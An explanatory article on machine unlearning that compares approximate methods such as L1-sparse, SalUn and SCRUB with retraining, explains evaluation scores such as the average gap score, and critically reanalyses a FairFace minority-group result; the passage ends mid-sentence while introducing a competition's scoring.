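# Incomplete forgetting in machine unlearning and retraining as the reference point

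## Unlearning, retraining and the scores that compare them

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on that record. A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight corresponds to a single person. Networks also memorise individual examples, so a model's behaviour can still show traces of a photograph after the file is deleted.

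Most of the pressure to solve this problem comes from privacy law. The usual reason for a deletion request is Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", according to *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025). California's Consumer Privacy Act contains a version of the same right. A growing body of research examines how far these rights apply to the weights of a trained model. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) judge that the methods from this research are not yet suitable for large-scale deployment.

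Developers have other reasons to remove data, such as wrong labels, outdated records or examples that an attacker planted. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that what counts as forgetting depends on why the data is being removed. A developer removing a harmful association wants the model to get the removed examples wrong as often as possible. For privacy, the error on those examples should rise only as high as it would be in a model that had never seen them, because an unusually high error can reveal that somebody asked for deletion. The usual reference point for privacy is therefore a model retrained without the removed examples.

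### Retraining and its cost

Unlearning divides a training set $D$ into the forget set $D_f$, which contains the examples to remove, and the retained set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$. The original model is trained on all of $D$. Plain retraining discards that model and trains a new one on $D_r$ alone, from the same starting point and with the same training method. The forget set has no influence on the new weights, so researchers call this procedure exact unlearning.

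Retraining can start from a pretrained network instead of a blank one. In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) begin both the original and the retrained model from a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, already trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet. They then train each for 30 epochs, or passes through the data. This kind of retraining is exact as long as the starting weights were not influenced by data from the people who want to be removed.

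Retraining is slow compared with approximate unlearning. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) timed both on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, after choosing a tenth of the training data at random for removal. Retraining took 43.3 minutes, against 2.7 minutes for the paper's own approximate method and 2.4 for an earlier one. Forty-three minutes may be acceptable once, but deletion requests keep arriving, and each retraining takes more computation as the model grows. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to reduce this computation while keeping unlearning exact, which is to split the data among several sub-models and retrain only those that a request affects. This saves nothing if the forget set is spread across all the sub-models, and the combined model may also be less accurate than a single one.

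Approximate unlearning lacks the guarantee. It changes the original model's weights to try to get close to the model that retraining would have produced. The formal definition of closeness bounds how well any test can tell unlearned models from retrained ones, but nobody knows the bound for most approximate methods, so researchers compare scores instead.

### How three approximate methods work

De Min and colleagues compare three established methods: L1-sparse, SalUn and SCRUB. *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) still lists all three among current "post-hoc" methods, which are applied to a model after ordinary training.

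L1-sparse builds on fine-tuning, the simplest approach. Fine-tuning continues to train the original model on the retained set for a few epochs, on the theory that the network will gradually forget data it is no longer trained on. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) used fine-tuning alone to remove a whole class of CIFAR-10 images. The fine-tuned network still classified about 77% of the removed images correctly, while a retrained network got none right. When they set 95% of the network's weights to zero before fine-tuning, the 77% fell to about 26%.

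That result suggested building sparsity into the fine-tuning itself. L1-sparse minimises

$$L(\theta; D_r) + \gamma_t \lVert\theta\rVert_1 ,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss on the retained set and $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. The second term pulls every weight towards zero. The retained data pull back on the weights they need, and the rest shrink, including (one hopes) those that mainly served the forget set. The strength of the pull falls as training goes on. In De Min and colleagues' version it follows $\gamma_t = (1 - t/T)\gamma$, with $t$ the current epoch and $T$ the total, so the early epochs do most of the shrinking and the later ones repair accuracy. Jia and colleagues tried constant, rising and falling schedules, and the falling one came closest to retraining on every score they reported. It still cost about three points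 of test accuracy. The forget set appears nowhere in this objective, so whatever forgetting occurs is a side effect.

SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, uses the forget set directly. It first computes the gradient of the loss on the forget set at the original weights $\theta_o$. For each weight, the gradient measures how much a small change would alter the model's performance on those examples. SalUn then marks the weights whose gradient is large in absolute value:

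$$m = \mathbb{1}\left(\left|\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_o; D_f)\right| \ge \tau\right).$$

Fan and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ at the median, which marks half the network. In the last stage SalUn gives every forget example a random wrong label and trains the marked weights on these mislabelled examples together with correctly labelled retained ones. The finished model is

$$\theta_u = m \odot (\theta_o + \Delta\theta) + (1 - m) \odot \theta_o ,$$

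where $\Delta\theta$ is the learned change and $\odot$ multiplies weight by weight. The unmarked half of the network keeps exactly the values it had before.

Training on random labels imitates retraining only crudely. In the CIFAR-10 test above, the retrained network classified about 95% of the forget set correctly without having trained on it, since the removed images resemble the ones that stayed. A network made to misclassify all of them would score far below the retrained network on this set. Including retained examples in the loss limits this effect, and a setting controls their weight.

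SCRUB works on the model's outputs. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $w^o$, and trains a second copy, with weights $w^u$, that starts out identical. For any input $x$ the two copies each assign a probability to every class, and

$$d(x; w^u) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(f(x; w^o)) \,\big\Vert\, p(f(x; w^u))\big)$$

measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities lie. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when they agree and has no upper limit. Write $\bar d(S)$ for the average of this distance over a set of examples $S$, and $\bar\ell(S)$ for the trained copy's average classification loss on the same set. SCRUB's objective is then

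$$\min_{w^u}\; \Big[\, \alpha\,\bar d(D_r) + \gamma\,\bar\ell(D_r) - \bar d(D_f) \,\Big].$$

The first term keeps the trained copy's outputs close to the original model's on the retained set. The second is the ordinary classification loss on the same data. The third has a minus sign, so minimising the total loss pushes the copy's outputs away from the original model's on the forget set. The constants $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the terms.

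Kurmanji and colleagues found that pushing and holding at the same time made the loss oscillate, so SCRUB alternates one epoch of pushing on the forget set with one of holding on the retained set. After a fixed number of rounds, the pushing stops and the holding continues, to repair damage to the retained data. De Min and colleagues stopped the pushing after three, five or seven epochs out of ten. The stopping point matters because the third term can keep falling as long as the outputs keep moving apart. For privacy uses, Kurmanji and colleagues add a "rewind". They save the model after every epoch, then return to the save whose error on the forget set is closest to the final model's error on comparable examples that it never trained on.

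All three methods start from weights trained partly on the forget set. L1-sparse has no term that refers to the forget set, and SalUn leaves half the weights unchanged. SCRUB trains the new model to match the original's outputs on the retained set, and those outputs also reflect training on the forget set. Each method could therefore leave residual influence, meaning any effect of the forget set that remains after unlearning, though this does not prove that a given unlearned model has any. Plain retraining rules out residual influence because it never uses the forget set.

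### Groups within the data

Most tests of unlearning draw the forget set at random from the whole training set. Cianfarani and Cohen point out that real requests will depend on who makes them. De Min and colleagues cite earlier work in which wealthier and more educated people were more likely to ask for removal. A real forget set can therefore consist mostly of data from one group of people.

De Min and colleagues define a group as a pair, $g = (y, a)$, where $y$ is the label the model has to predict and $a$ is a protected attribute such as gender or ethnicity. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the label is whether the person is blond and the attribute is gender, which gives four groups. Blond men are a minority group, meaning one with few examples in the original training data. They make up 0.8% of that data, while non-blond women make up 44%.

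The unlearning ratio is the share of one group's training examples that a request removes. The ratio can be high even when the forget set is very small. Waterbirds, another of the datasets, has 4,795 artificial training images, each made by pasting a cut-out bird onto a land or water background. Only 56 of them show waterbirds on land. At an unlearning ratio of 0.5 for that group, a request removes 28 images, which is half of the group but only about 0.6% of the training images.

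### What the scores measure

Four of the common scores are accuracies, and they differ only in the examples on which the tester runs the model. For a model $f$ and a set of examples $S$,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y) \in S} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x) = y\big],$$

the fraction that the model classifies correctly. Forget accuracy uses the forget set, retained accuracy the retained set, and test accuracy a collection of examples that no model trained on. Group test accuracy uses only the test examples from the group that dominates the forget set.

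The ideal forget accuracy is easy to misjudge because it depends on which data was removed. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) defines the ideal as the accuracy of a model that never trained on the data, and describes it as either random guessing or the model's normal performance on unseen examples. A retrained model scores zero on a class that was removed entirely, but about 95% on a random tenth of CIFAR-10 that was removed.

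When the forget set comes from one group, it is useful to compare forget accuracy with group test accuracy. Both measure performance on the same kind of example, but the original model was trained on the forget set and not on the test set. In the Waterbirds experiment with an unlearning ratio of 0.5, the original model scored 84.5% on the forget set and 56.6% on unseen birds of the same group, which suggests that it had memorised images. A retrained model, which had seen neither set, scored 52.4% and 49.4%.

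Membership-inference efficacy comes from a different kind of test. Membership inference tries to guess from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. The tester collects the model's losses on retained examples (members) and on held-out examples (non-members), and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. The tester then runs that classifier on the forget set and counts how many examples it labels as non-members:

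$$\text{MIA-efficacy} = \frac{\text{forget examples labelled as non-members}}{|D_f|}.$$

A higher value means that more of the forget set looks unseen. Fan and colleagues measured about 13% on CIFAR-10 for a retrained model, even though it had never seen any of the forget examples. The retrained network was as confident on most of those images as on its own training data, so the classifier took them for members. The target is again the retrained model's score rather than 100%.

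Equalized odds measures fairness. For a yes-or-no prediction $\hat{Y}$, a true label $Y$ and a protected attribute $A$ with two values, it is

$$\mathrm{EO} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \Big| P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=0) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=1) \Big|.$$

Suppose a model calls 90% of blond women blond but only 40% of blond men, and wrongly calls 5% of non-blond women blond and 1% of non-blond men. The two differences are 50 and 4 points, so the score is their average, 27. A lower score is fairer, and zero means that neither rate depends on the protected attribute.

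### The average gap score

Six numbers per model are hard to rank, so researchers fold them into one. The average gap score is 100 minus the mean absolute difference, in points, between the unlearned model and a chosen reference:

$$\text{average gap score} = 100 - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{s \in R} \big| m(\theta_u^s) - m(\theta_r^s) \big| .$$

Here $M$ is the set of metrics, $R$ the set of repeated runs with different random seeds, and $\theta_u^s$ and $\theta_r^s$ are the unlearned and reference models from run $s$. The reference model often comes from plain retraining, but De Min and colleagues use reweighted retraining, which samples the shrunken groups more often.

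An invented example with a single run shows the arithmetic.

| Metric | Retrained reference | Model A | Model B | Absolute difference (A and B alike) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained accuracy | 97 | 96 | 98 | 1 |
| Forget accuracy | 60 | 66 | 54 | 6 |
| Test accuracy | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Membership-inference efficacy | 12 | 9 | 15 | 3 |
| Equalized odds | 14 | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| Group test accuracy | 58 | 64 | 52 | 6 |

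For both models, the absolute differences add up to 18, which gives a mean of 3 over six metrics and a score of 97. The scores are equal even though Model A is better than the reference on the group that lost data and Model B is worse, because the score ignores the direction of each difference. It also doesn't show how the differences are spread across the metrics. A model that matched the reference on five metrics and was 18 points higher on group test accuracy would also score 97.

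The gap also depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after averaging over runs. The formula in De Min and colleagues' appendix averages first, but according to a footnote, their tables take the absolute difference for each run and then average, as above. In one CelebA test, SalUn's forget accuracy averaged 42.9% against the reference's 39.7%, a difference of 3.2 points. The recorded gap is 8.2 points because some runs scored above the reference and others below, and these differences do not cancel when the absolute value is taken first.

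Papers differ in what they call these scores and in whether higher or lower is better. Fan and colleagues report an "average gap", the mean difference over four metrics, so lower is better. Their 1.15 for SalUn on CIFAR-10 would be 98.85 on the scale used here. Jia and colleagues call the same kind of quantity "disparity average".

The abbreviation "UA" is more misleading. In both of those papers it stands for unlearning accuracy, which is one minus forget accuracy, so a high value means that the model gets most of the forget set wrong. De Min and colleagues take much of their evaluation from the same two papers but use "UA" for forget accuracy itself, so a high value means the opposite. *Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 18 methods, uses "FA" for forget accuracy. A retrained model's UA of 5.24 in Fan and colleagues' results is therefore a forget accuracy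 of 94.76%, whereas a UA of 57.8 in De Min and colleagues' results is a forget accuracy of 57.8%. The average gap score is the same under either convention, because subtracting the unlearned and retrained models' accuracies from one doesn't change the difference between them.

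## The experiment in which an unlearned model kept more minority-group accuracy than retraining

The average gap score doesn't show which model did better on the group that lost data. De Min and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, December 2025) removed 90% of the training images of certain groups, including two minority groups, from a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. On those two minority groups, a model unlearned with SCRUB was right 56.25% of the time, while a model retrained without the images was right only 31.25% of the time. De Min and colleagues took this as a sign that SCRUB had probably failed to forget.

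### The design

The image tests use a ResNet-18 and three datasets. On CelebA the group that loses data is blond men, and on Waterbirds it is waterbirds on land. On the third dataset, FairFace, the model sorts faces into nine age bands. *FairFace* (2019), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes 108,501 photographs from Flickr, collected with an emphasis on balance between seven racial groups. Each combination of age band and ethnicity counts as a group, which makes 63 groups. For their main tests, De Min and colleagues picked one at random, African Americans aged 20 to 29.

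In these main tests, the whole forget set comes from a single group. De Min and colleagues call this the worst case because it changes the make-up of the retained set so much. They use unlearning ratios of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and train a separate original model for each ratio. They run every test with three random seeds, and the scores below are averages unless stated otherwise.

Two other tests use forget sets drawn from 9 and 25 FairFace groups, respectively, at a ratio of 0.5. A third test uses the same ratio but replaces the images with text from MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The 56.25% comes from a comparison of small and large groups.

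### Why retraining loses accuracy on a group

Plain retraining lowers accuracy on the group that the forget set came from. The original CelebA model classifies about 41% of unseen blond men correctly. Retraining without a tenth of the group's training images lowers this to 39.6%, without half to 34.4%, and without nine tenths to 25.4%. Removing nine tenths reduces blond men from 0.8% of the training data to 0.1%.

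Part of the reason is the way training weighs mistakes. The average training loss is a sum over groups,

$$L(\theta) = \sum_g \pi_g \, L_g(\theta),$$

where $\pi_g$ is the group's share of the training data and $L_g$ is the average loss on that group. When the share shrinks, the model pays less for getting the group wrong. A model that leans towards "not blond" whenever it sees a man makes few mistakes on CelebA even before any deletion, because blond men are so rare. After a 90% removal, those mistakes weigh about a tenth as much as before, and training has even less reason to correct them.

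Accuracy also falls because the model has fewer images to learn from. Reweighted retraining helps separate the two effects, because it restores the group's share of the sampling but not the removed images. On CelebA at a ratio of 0.5, it brought accuracy on blond men to 41.3%, slightly above the original model's 40.6%, so nearly all of the loss there came from the smaller share.

On Waterbirds, by contrast, restoring the group's share helped very little. At a ratio of 0.9, only about six of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land remain. The original model scored 55.9% on this group, plain retraining 41.7% and reweighted retraining 43.0%. De Min and colleagues suggest that the network is trained on the few remaining images so often that it overfits to them.

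Large groups usually lose less accuracy when their images are removed. When De Min and colleagues cut non-blond women from 44% of the CelebA training data to 7%, accuracy on that group fell only mildly. But a large group can still lose a lot of accuracy. Their appendix lists African Americans aged 20 to 29 as one of FairFace's majority groups, but removing 90% of this group's images lowered accuracy on it from 69.0% to 37.1%, twice the drop for blond men.

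The likely explanation is that most of the African American faces left in the training data belong to other age bands, so the retrained model rarely places an African American face in the 20–29 band. The rise in the equalized odds score from 5.5 to 23.1 supports this. On FairFace, the score compares how often the model predicts "20 to 29" for African Americans and for everyone else. Accuracy over the whole test set fell only from 56.6% to 56.0%.

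A method that matched plain retraining perfectly would reproduce these losses, so De Min and colleagues treat a smaller loss as a possible sign of incomplete forgetting.

### The FairFace result and the inference from it

In the comparison of small and large groups, the FairFace minority groups were Middle Easterners over 70 and Caucasians aged 60 to 69. The majority groups were African Americans aged 20 to 29 and Southeast Asians aged 30 to 39. At a ratio of 0.9, SCRUB scored 56.25% on the minority groups. SalUn came second among the unlearning methods with 38.54%, and plain retraining scored 31.25%.

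The argument that De Min and colleagues build on these figures, with its unstated steps filled in, runs as follows:

1. Removing most of a group's training images lowers a retrained model's accuracy on that group.
2. The retrained model never used the removed images, so its 31.25% reflects what the retained images can teach.
3. SCRUB starts from a model that did learn from the removed images, and it ended 25 points higher.
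4. In general, the less a method forgets, the more of the group's accuracy it keeps.
5. SCRUB therefore probably failed to forget the removed images properly.

The conclusion is cautious ("likely"), and the argument is reasonable as a first guess. Its weakest point is the assumption that a plainly retrained model learns everything it can from the retained images. On African Americans aged 20 to 29, at the same ratio of 0.9, reweighted retraining scored 53.9% against 37.1% for plain retraining. Neither model had seen the removed images, so a gap of almost 17 points can arise without residual influence, because one model learns more from the retained images. The comparison of small and large groups does not include reweighted retraining, so it doesn't show how much of SCRUB's 25 points could have arisen this way.

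### Evidence from the other tests

De Min and colleagues support the inference with their main FairFace results, which they say already pointed to a failure by SCRUB. Those results concern a different group, African Americans aged 20 to 29, and a ratio of 0.5. The table shows them alongside results from the other single-group tests. Each cell gives forget accuracy, then group test accuracy, both in per cent.

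| Group that lost data | Ratio | Original model | Plain retraining | L1-sparse | SalUn | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men | 0.5 | 41.9 / 40.6 | 31.3 / 34.4 | 29.0 / 30.4 | 29.3 / 30.6 | 35.1 / 35.9 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.5 | 84.5 / 56.6 | 52.4 / 49.4 | 59.5 / 48.8 | 50.0 / 39.3 | 60.7 / 41.7 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | 0.9 | 76.0 / 55.9 | 41.3 / 41.7 | 60.0 / 49.9 | 40.0 / 30.8 | 30.7 / 25.1 |
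| FairFace, African Americans aged 20–29 | 0.5 | 79.0 / 71.2 | 57.8 / 58.7 | 74.1 / 69.4 | 66.6 / 60.3 | 65.4 / 61.3 |
| FairFace, African Americans aged 20–29 | 0.9 | 77.5 / 69.0 | 38.5 / 37.1 | 57.1 / 51.0 | 46.5 / 42.8 | 52.7 / 48.7 |

In the FairFace test at 0.5, all four approximate methods had higher forget accuracy than plain retraining, which De Min and colleagues read as partial forgetting. On that reading, SCRUB came closest to full forgetting, with 65.4% against the retrained model's 57.8%. Their own method, MIU, was furthest at 74.7%, which they attribute to a component that protects group accuracy rather than to poor unlearning.

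An earlier version of the paper probably explains the mismatch. It made the same argument at the same point in the appendix, but its example was L1-sparse on African Americans aged 20 to 29. The cited results fit that example well, since L1-sparse scored 74.1% on the forget set and 69.4% on unseen images of the group, far above retraining on both. The published version replaced the example with SCRUB and the minority groups but kept the reference to the main results.

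Other FairFace tests support the suspicion about SCRUB better than the one De Min and colleagues cite. At a ratio of 0.9, SCRUB's forget accuracy on African Americans aged 20 to 29 was 52.7%, 14 points above plain retraining, and its test accuracy on that group was almost 12 points higher. SCRUB was seven points worse than retraining on the retained set in that test, so it had not produced a better model overall. When the forget set came from nine groups, SCRUB's forget accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 60.1% for retraining, 69.9% for L1-sparse and 64.6% for SalUn.

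The results for one group are a poor guide to another, though, because how much accuracy a method keeps seems to depend on the group as well as the method. At a ratio of 0.9, L1-sparse kept more accuracy than SCRUB on African Americans aged 20 to 29. On the minority groups at the same ratio, SCRUB came first by a wide margin. SalUn came second with 38.54%, so L1-sparse scored no higher than that.

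On Waterbirds, however, SCRUB kept less minority-group accuracy than retraining. At a ratio of 0.9, it scored 25.1% on unseen waterbirds on land, against 41.7% for plain retraining, and its forget accuracy was about 11 points lower than retraining's. SCRUB's updates on the forget set seem to have damaged accuracy on the whole group here. The method therefore does not generally keep more group accuracy than retraining.

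The results also give some reason to doubt that less forgetting means higher group accuracy. De Min and colleagues report that forget accuracy and group test accuracy correlate strongly on all three image datasets. In several individual tests, however, SCRUB had higher forget accuracy than retraining but lower group test accuracy. On Waterbirds at 0.5, it scored 60.7% on the forget set against 52.4% for retraining, but 41.7% on unseen images of the group against 49.4%. The differences on MultiNLI were smaller but in the same direction, with forget accuracy of 56.8% against 53.0% and group test accuracy of 47.6% against 50.8%.

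The FairFace test with 25 groups is another case. Its forget set included Middle Easterners over 70, one of the two minority groups behind the 56.25% figure. SCRUB's forget accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 55.5% for the retrained model, but its group test accuracy was slightly lower, at 55.2% compared with 56.0%. A model can therefore do better than a retrained one on the removed photographs without doing better on other people from the same groups. These scores pool all 25 groups, so they don't give either model's accuracy on Middle Easterners over 70.

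De Min and colleagues don't report the score that would help most, the forget accuracy for the runs that produced the 56.25%. They promise appendix tables with every metric for the comparison of small and large groups, but the single-group FairFace tables there cover only African Americans aged 20 to 29. If SCRUB had scored much higher on the removed photographs of older people than on unseen ones, that would have suggested memorised images.

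Even forget accuracy on the whole forget set might not have been enough. De Min and colleagues say the CelebA version of this comparison removed the small and large groups together. If they did the same on FairFace, the two majority groups made up most of the forget set, and the score would mainly have reflected accuracy on them. A useful check would need forget accuracy on the minority groups alone.

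### How many photographs the result rests on

De Min and colleagues do not say how many test images the two minority groups contain. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for FairFace* lists 10,954 validation images, or about 174 per group if they were split evenly over 63 groups. The real numbers are probably much lower, because the dataset's designers aimed for balance by race but not by age, and De Min and colleagues chose these two groups for being small.

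The percentages themselves give a clue. All three are multiples of 1/96, to the precision given:

$$56.25\% = \frac{54}{96}, \qquad 38.54\% \approx \frac{37}{96}, \qquad 31.25\% = \frac{30}{96}.$$

The smallest denominator that fits all three is 96, which is three times 32, and De Min and colleagues average their scores over three runs. The simplest reading is that the two minority groups have 32 test photographs between them and that each model classified them three times. If so, SCRUB classified an average of 18 of the 32 correctly, and plain retraining 10.

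This is an inference from the digits. The number of photographs could also be 64 or another multiple of 32. The figures could instead be averages of two group accuracies, in which case they might be based on even fewer photographs. But if the test set were large, three unrelated percentages would be unlikely to all be multiples of 1/32.

A rough standard error follows from this estimate. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies and each comes from $n$ independent predictions, the standard error of their difference is

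$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With $n = 96$, the standard error of the 25-point gap between SCRUB and retraining is about 7 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 11 to 39 points. But the three runs use the same photographs, and a face that is hard for one run is likely to be hard for the others. With $n = 32$, which assumes the repeat runs add no information, the standard error is about 12 points and the range is about 1.5 to 48.5 points. The true standard error is probably between these two values.

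The formula may overstate the error because SCRUB and the retrained model classified the same photographs. If they tended to fail on the same ones, the difference between them is more certain than the formula implies, but checking this would require the individual predictions. The formula may also understate the error because it leaves out any variation between training runs beyond what the test images cause, which can be sizeable. On African Americans aged 20 to 29 at the same ratio, SCRUB's group test accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.9 points over three runs.

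De Min and colleagues chose this example because SCRUB stood out in a figure that covers three datasets, small and large groups, three ratios and several methods. The most extreme of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller gap.

SCRUB probably did classify these groups better than the retrained model, but the evidence fits an advantage of a few points as well as one of thirty. SalUn's 7.3-point lead over retraining is about one standard error even with $n = 96$, so it could easily be due to chance. More random seeds would reduce the noise from training but not the noise from having so few test photographs. A firmer estimate would need more photographs of older people from these groups, all excluded from every model's training data.

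## The view that any excess over retraining is incomplete forgetting

De Min and colleagues interpret SCRUB's FairFace score in line with the more general view that a model that outperforms a retrained one still holds something it should have lost. The argument for this view starts from what a deletion request means. A person who withdraws a photograph wants the model to be as it would have been if the developer had never used the picture. Retraining on the retained set produces that model by construction, however networks store information.

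Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper about language models, that researchers should use the word "unlearning" only for this goal. Specifying the forget set fixes the right answer, and a developer can compare a model with that answer. Other goals called unlearning, such as making a model refuse to discuss a person, depend on somebody's decision about what to block.

### The formal definition

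Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two retraining runs give slightly different models. The definition therefore compares how likely each outcome is under the two procedures. Let $\theta_r$ be a model from plain retraining and $\theta_u$ a model from unlearning, each with fresh random seeds. A method achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $C$ of possible models,

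$$\Pr[\theta_r \in C] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_u \in C] + \delta ,$$

$$\Pr[\theta_u \in C] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_r \in C] + \delta .$$

The set $C$ can be anything a tester might check, such as "all models that classify more than half of unseen blond men correctly". The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two probabilities through the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$, which is 1 at $\varepsilon = 0$ and about 1.65 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The number $\delta$ is a small extra allowance that matters mostly for rare outcomes, where ratios can be huge. When both are zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) calls this guarantee "immediate" for retraining.

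Suppose 4% of retrained models classify more than half of unseen blond men correctly, but 60% of unlearned models do. With $\delta = 0$, the second inequality requires $e^{\varepsilon}$ to be at least 15, so $\varepsilon$ is at least 2.7 and the two kinds of model are easy to tell apart. If the percentages were swapped, the first inequality would give the same result, because the definition measures how much the models differ, regardless of which are better.

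Triantafillou and colleagues apply the definition to one dataset and one forget set at a time, and they describe this as weaker than earlier definitions. Certified removal is stricter and requires the bound to hold for any forget set drawn from the data.

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) uses an attacker to reach the same standard. The data is divided into a retained set, a forget set and a test set, with the forget and test sets equal in size. The developer trains a model on the retained and forget sets, then unlearns the forget set. The attacker receives the resulting model and some examples, all from the forget set or all from the test set, and has to guess which set they came from. The attacker's advantage is the difference between how often it answers "test set" in the two cases, averaged over all possible ways to divide the data.

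This advantage is exactly zero for every attacker against a retrained model. Each division is paired with another in which the forget set and the test set are swapped. Retraining uses neither set, so it gives the same model in both cases, and any bias the attacker has towards particular examples cancels out. An ordinary membership-inference score has no such guarantee. Tu and colleagues point out that an approximate method can score better than retraining simply because the attack makes mistakes.

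### Why the target is neither zero nor chance

A network retrained without a randomly chosen forget set of CIFAR-10 images still classifies about 95% of that set correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. To lower that accuracy to 10%, a developer would have to destroy knowledge that the retained images support.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, searched for the images that are hardest to forget. Their algorithm trains a network to do well on the images outside a candidate forget set and badly on those inside it. It then shifts the candidate set towards images that the network still gets right, and repeats both steps.

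Networks retrained without the images chosen in this way classified every one of them correctly, in ten trials at each of four forget-set sizes, from 1% to 20% of the training data. For random forget sets of the same sizes, the retrained networks scored between 94% and 95%. Test accuracy was slightly higher after removing the chosen images than after removing random ones, so the chosen images had added little to what the networks could learn from the rest. The correct forget accuracy for the chosen sets is 100%, the same as for a model that had forgotten nothing.

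On CelebA, blond women made up a large part of the hardest forget set that the search found. Their hair colour is easy for a network to learn because blond hair is correlated with being female in that dataset. By contrast, retraining after a large removal sharply lowers accuracy on blond men. The right target for a group therefore depends on how much a model can learn about it from the retained data, which is hard to know without retraining.

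### Why a score below retraining is also a departure

SalUn would look excellent on these hard forget sets if forgetting meant doing as badly as possible on the removed examples. After it unlearned a tenth of CIFAR-10 chosen by the search, a membership-inference test labelled 96% of the removed images as unseen, compared with none for the retrained network. SalUn still classified 99% of the images correctly, so the difference probably lies in its confidence. Training on random labels seems to have lowered its confidence on images that any normally trained network classifies easily.

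Like an unusually high error, this low confidence can help an outsider work out which photographs somebody asked to remove. Fan and colleagues say that methods that relabel the forget set give a "false" sense of effectiveness here. Their evidence is less clear for boundary shrinking, another relabelling method. It classified only 70% of the removed images correctly, but its test accuracy also fell to 72%, while SalUn's stayed at 94%, so much of boundary shrinking's shortfall on the removed images was general damage to the model.

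Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, found a similar trace after the removal of a whole class. Existing methods lower the probability that the model gives to the removed class but do little to control where that probability goes. A network trained without cats may classify most cats as dogs, whereas one that has merely learned to avoid the answer "cat" may distribute its predictions differently. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny built a membership-inference test that uses the probabilities of neighbouring classes, and it could detect the removed examples.

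The same concern applies when the forget set consists of particular people. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) removes individuals from the training data of a system that rates how engaged people are. It warns that an update can "trivially damage predictions on forgotten subjects" without bringing the model closer to a retrained one. On this view, SCRUB's low score on waterbirds on land is as much a failure as its high score on older people's faces.

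### Skill on a group as residual influence

The examples so far concern the removed data. In contrast, SCRUB's 56.25% is its accuracy on other people from the same groups, whose photographs no model had trained on. A critic might say that this accuracy reflects general knowledge about older faces and has nothing to do with the people whose data were removed.

Yoon and colleagues reject that distinction. They use the term "derived capability" for a skill that plausibly comes from the forget set and extends beyond the examples in it. Their main illustration is a model trained without permission on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems. If those solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, it still benefits from them on new problems even after the developer makes it refuse the original ones. Yoon and colleagues would settle such cases by checking whether a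 retrained model has the skill. If it doesn't, an unlearned model that keeps the skill shows remaining influence from the forget set. If it does, unlearning should leave the skill alone.

The original model, for example, learned to recognise the age of older Middle Eastern faces partly from photographs that were later in the forget set. The retrained model, which never saw those photographs, was right about such faces only 31.25% of the time. Under Yoon and colleagues' rule, if the unlearned model reliably scores higher than that, it is a sign of residual influence, even if the model misclassifies every removed photograph.

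People who hold this view accept the uncomfortable consequence that the correct result of unlearning may be a less capable model. In their view, a method designed to preserve a skill learned from the forget set solves a different problem, though it may be useful. The loss falls on people from the same group who never requested deletion. But an exception for skills that serve the group would let a developer keep much of the removed data's value. For example, a company could delete the photographs of everyone over 70 who objected and still sell the age estimates that those photographs made possible.

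There is also some evidence that approximate methods do worse with rare data. In *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of choosing forget sets at random. They planted examples containing personal information in the training data of language models to represent minority records. After unlearning, they measured at least 20% more privacy leakage for these examples across several methods and model sizes. This makes incomplete forgetting a more plausible explanation for a surplus on a minority group, but doesn't settle the matter, because they tested for traces of the removed records and not for better performance on new people.

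### How a competition turned the definition into a test

The first unlearning competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference drew 1,121 teams in late 2023. The task resembles the FairFace experiment. A ResNet-18 estimates age from photographs of faces, and some of the people in the training data ask for their photographs to be removed. The forget set was about 2% of the data, and the organisers put all of a person's photographs in either the forget set or the retained set. The teams submitted code without seeing the photographs or the models.

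Triantafillou and colleagues, who ran the competition, scored each entry in these steps:

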